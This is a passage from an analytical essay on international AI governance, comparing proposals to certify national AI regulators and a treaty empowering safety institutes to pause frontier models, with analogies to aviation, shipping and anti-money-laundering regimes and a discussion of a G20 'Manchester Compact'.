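| Trager and colleagues | Feed their work into the new organisation's rules | An organisation sets minimum rules and certifies countries |
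| Scholefield and colleagues | Contribute if they are quick enough | AI safety institutes audit models and can require a pause |

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues' proposal covers certification in the most detail. They call it jurisdictional certification because an international organisation would certify a state's regulatory system, not its companies or their models.

1. The new organisation sets minimum rules together with national regulators. Its board would include countries with and without frontier developers, as well as technical experts and civil society.
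2. Each state puts the rules into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for large training projects, for the companies that run them and for large data centres.
3. The organisation audits the state. It checks whether the law matches the minimum rules and whether the regulator can reliably enforce them.
4. States that pass receive a certificate. The organisation can help those that fail to improve.
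5. Certified states restrict trade with uncertified ones. They refuse imports of products that rely on AI from those countries, and may stop selling them advanced chips.

If a country with two frontier developers applied for certification, the auditors would ask for the licensing law, the regulator's budget, its files on recent models and a record of what it did when a model didn't meet the requirements. They wouldn't need to run the models. If the regulator had approved every model within a day without reading the test results, the country should fail, even if the models were safe.

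The organisation would thus audit regulators as an accreditor audits certifiers. Its auditors, like an accreditor's, would see only a sample of the regulators' work, on visits announced in advance.

The minimum rules would need frequent revision. Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that licensing could start at 10²⁴ calculations used in training, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations, so powerful models soon fall below any fixed threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to review such thresholds as often as every couple of months, which is less time than an ISO/IEC committee takes to vote on a draft.

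Small countries may not be able to afford a specialist regulator. At their request, the organisation could monitor companies for them and leave them the power to punish offenders. Trager and colleagues expect this to cost less than building a separate agency in each country.

Every government would prefer others to bear the cost of punishing an offender, so Trager and colleagues suggest making trade restrictions on uncertified countries a condition of certification. A state that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, so members would enforce the rules by default. They concede that such an agreement would be harder to start and could collapse if a country with a large market left.

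### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues model their proposal on three organisations that already audit states. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) are UN agencies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a group of governments that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing.

| | What the auditors examine | What can follow a bad result |
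|---|---|---|
| ICAO | How a state oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic services | Other countries keep its airlines out |
| IMO | Whether a state applies international shipping rules | Foreign ports detain its ships or turn them away |
| FATF | Whether a state has the required laws and whether they work | The state goes on a public "grey" or "black" list, which can put off banks and investors |
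| The proposed AI organisation | Whether a state has the minimum AI rules and enforces them | Members restrict trade in AI products and chips |

ICAO and the IMO leave enforcement to their members. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO's standards and can bar its airlines from flying to the United States if it does not. A country with a poor audit can also get help. After ICAO found problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train the staff.

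The most useful measured result comes from the FATF. In 2012, 36 per cent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations, and by 2022, 76 per cent did. This is good evidence that audits, combined with a threat to a country's access to finance, can get governments to change their laws, but much weaker evidence that the laws reduced crime. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to assess, since criminals hide their transactions. A country could likewise pass an exemplary AI law without making its developers any safer.

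Trager and colleagues point out that there were 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although airlines by then carried thousands of times more passengers. But aircraft, engines and navigation improved enormously in those years, so it is hard to tell from these figures how much ICAO's audits contributed.

A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which both Trager's and Scholefield's groups cite, offers more general support. It found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those on trade and finance did better. Trade treaties may succeed because governments want the trade anyway, so adding trade penalties to a safety agreement won't necessarily make it work.

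AI also lacks the physical checkpoints that help in aviation and shipping. A plane has to land and a ship has to enter a port, where an official can stop it. But a company can use a foreign model over the internet to design a car part, and a customs officer inspecting the finished car could not tell whether an uncertified country's AI had helped design it. The restrictions would be easier to apply to chips and to companies that openly sell access to a model.

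### When a state would join

Roughly speaking, trade restrictions give a state reason to join the certification body when the market access it would otherwise lose is worth more to it than the cost of complying plus the control it would give up.

The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars a year. The small exporter sells AI services mainly to member countries and imports all its chips. The large state has a big home market and its own frontier developers, as does its main rival.

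| | Small exporter | Large state, rival outside | Large state, rival also joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access lost by staying out | 3 | 15 | 35 |
| Cost of complying | 0.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of the control given up | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Gain from joining | 2.2 | −30 | 10 |

The small exporter joins because it depends on foreign customers and has no frontier developer for the rules to slow down. The large state could do without much of the foreign trade, and it fears that its developers would have to follow rules that its rival's developers could ignore. If the rival also joins, the group's market becomes much more valuable, and the loss of control matters less because both states must follow the same rules.

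Two such states could therefore both stay out, each waiting for the other, even though both would gain from membership. Judging by the same numbers, they should probably join at the same time, perhaps under an agreement that takes effect only when both have ratified it.

The value of control determines the result for the large state, and it is the hardest figure to check. Nobody can look up what a lead in frontier AI is worth to a government, so a reluctant government can always claim that it would lose too much by joining. The calculation also omits the agreement's safety benefits. A government that seriously feared a catastrophe might accept a large economic loss to prevent one, but it would also benefit from other countries' caution even if it didn't join.

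### A treaty with the power to pause a model

Scholefield and colleagues propose a more intrusive system, a conditional AI safety treaty covering models above a threshold of computing power. AI safety institutes in the member countries would set the threshold. They or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state where the developer worked would have to ensure that development paused.

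The institutes could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. Nuclear regulators already use such levels. The American regulator's goal is for each reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Nuclear engineers can estimate that chance partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a frontier model has no equivalent components.

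The institutes would only have to find a danger to pause a model, but in practice they would need convincing evidence before stopping a project worth billions. A high score on biology questions would not be enough. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti, who suggests designing tests that would persuade sceptical officials, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would need a harmless substitute for the weapon, and people could argue afterwards about how similar the two tasks were.

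The existing certification system could do part of the work. Under the treaty, accredited private firms could audit a developer's security and risk management, which is close to what ISO/IEC 42001 auditors do now. The model tests would be harder to share across borders. Secrecy rules may prevent an institute from closely examining models developed abroad, so the American institute would test American models and other members would have to accept its findings.

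### Trade law

Any system that punishes outsiders by restricting trade must comply with WTO rules. Trager and colleagues think their proposed system would, at first sight, comply because the rules have exceptions for protecting life and health and for national security. They expect a dispute panel to weigh how important the aim is, how much the restriction contributes to that aim, how badly the restriction affects trade, and whether a milder measure would be enough.

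The last of these looks like the weak point. Suppose a careful developer in an uncertified country offers to let an independent evaluator test its model. The country's government could argue that accepting the evaluation would be milder than banning all the country's AI. Supporters of the ban could answer that an evaluation covers one model at one time, and that without a competent regulator nobody would stop the developer from releasing something worse next year. This answer is reasonable for frontier models but less convincing for a hiring tool, which a laboratory can easily retest.

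Trager and colleagues argue that restrictions based on internationally agreed standards would probably be lawful if they were effective. A closed group of allies could rely less on that argument, because its rules might not count as international standards.

### A bloc without the United States or China

Neither the United States nor China shows much sign of joining an international certification body. The American government prefers voluntary promises such as the White House Accord, and China has founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

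Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller group and adding members later. Allies share secrets more readily and can agree sooner. The small group might also encourage a wider agreement, because countries that held out for too much would know the others could go ahead without them. Ho and colleagues see the same advantages, but warn that a club may find it harder to recruit countries that had no part in writing its rules.

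A bloc without one of the two would also be less attractive to small countries. If the exporter in the table sold only a fifth as much to members, staying out would lose it 0.6 billion dollars but save it 0.8 billion, so it wouldn't join. If it sold as much to members as before but relied on cheap Chinese models worth 2.5 billion a year to its economy, a requirement to restrict AI from China would turn its gain of 2.2 billion from joining into a loss of 0.3 billion.

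Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. This seems right for the most dangerous models, whose harms would cross borders, but a smaller bloc could still do useful work on narrow systems.

### Secret development

Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI because they expect military agreements to take much longer. They hope that experience with civilian rules will help governments write military ones later. Until then, a government could avoid the civilian rules by moving a project into its defence ministry. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally cover military models too, which would close this loophole in principle but make the treaty much harder to agree.

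Inspectors could look for secret training projects by tracking the computers those projects need. Governments could require chip makers to report sales and cloud companies to report very large customers. Satellites and infrared cameras can help find data centres, and electricity use can show how busy they are. Scholefield and colleagues also suggest inspections at short notice, like those that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request when they suspect cheating.

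These methods work best against a new project that needs a huge data centre and less well against a stolen model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Scholefield and colleagues also mention chips that could report their location or detect unauthorised use, but these need more research, and owners might have to replace or modify the chips they already have.

Governments also worry that inspectors will pass on secrets. Trager and colleagues propose that each country's own regulator deal with its developers, so that the international auditors see much less. This protects trade secrets, but it also gives the regulator control of the evidence. A government that wanted to hide a dangerous project by its leading company could show the auditors a well-run regulatory office without disclosing the project.

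After the Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned that Iraq had hidden nuclear sites. As a partial solution, it began to consider reports from national intelligence services, checking them itself and limiting which staff could see them. An AI organisation could do the same, which would give members somewhere to take evidence against a rival they suspected. Trager and colleagues admit that countries would still withhold some information they should share. Ho and colleagues are also cautious, noting that governments have never agreed on how to verify the ban on biological weapons.

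### Rules weak enough for everyone

An organisation that wants many members has a reason to set weak minimum rules. If the rules only required developers to "test for dangerous capabilities", a state could be certified even if its regulator accepted any test. As with ISO/IEC 42001, auditors could confirm that the regulator was following the rules, but not that the rules were adequate.

Trager and colleagues reply that countries need to agree only on minimum standards for the risks they share, above all threats to public safety. Countries that want stricter rules could adopt them among themselves. Each state could still decide for itself on privacy and similar matters, where values differ more. This is sensible, but nobody knows how to set a pass mark for the shared risks from frontier models. An early agreement would probably cover licences, security and incident reports, which is still more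 than most countries require now.

The choice of who votes could also weaken the rules. Trager and colleagues consider reserving seats for the most advanced AI countries, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. Those countries understand the models best and might refuse to join without extra influence. They also have the most to lose from strict rules, so a board they dominated might keep the minimum standards low.

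### The United Nations and Britain's Manchester Compact

The UN has so far not proposed a body to certify AI. Its High-level Advisory Body on AI considered an international AI agency in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) but did not recommend one at the time. It proposed an exchange where standards bodies, companies and civil society could keep a register of AI standards and identify gaps in them. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments.

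The panel assesses evidence and has no power to inspect developers or regulators. Its reports could help governments agree on which dangers require a minimum rule, but the UN would need a separate body to write the rule and audit countries' compliance. Trager and colleagues are unsure whether that body should belong to the UN, because the permanent members of the Security Council disagree more about AI than about aviation.

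Britain plans to use a smaller forum, the G20. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

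The plan for independent checks comes closest to certification. To make it work, the G20 would have to decide who counts as independent, what an evaluator may see, and whether members will accept one another's reports. An ISO/IEC standard for evaluators, backed by accreditation, could settle the first two questions. A common form for reporting incidents would be easier still, because countries could use it without agreeing on how much risk to accept.

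The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the compact an advantage over an agreement among allies. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could remove anything it disliked from the text. The G7 founded the FATF without a treaty, and the G20 could set up a similar group to audit how its members regulate AI. However, the G7 countries were allies when they founded the FATF, while the United States and China are competing to lead the world in AI.
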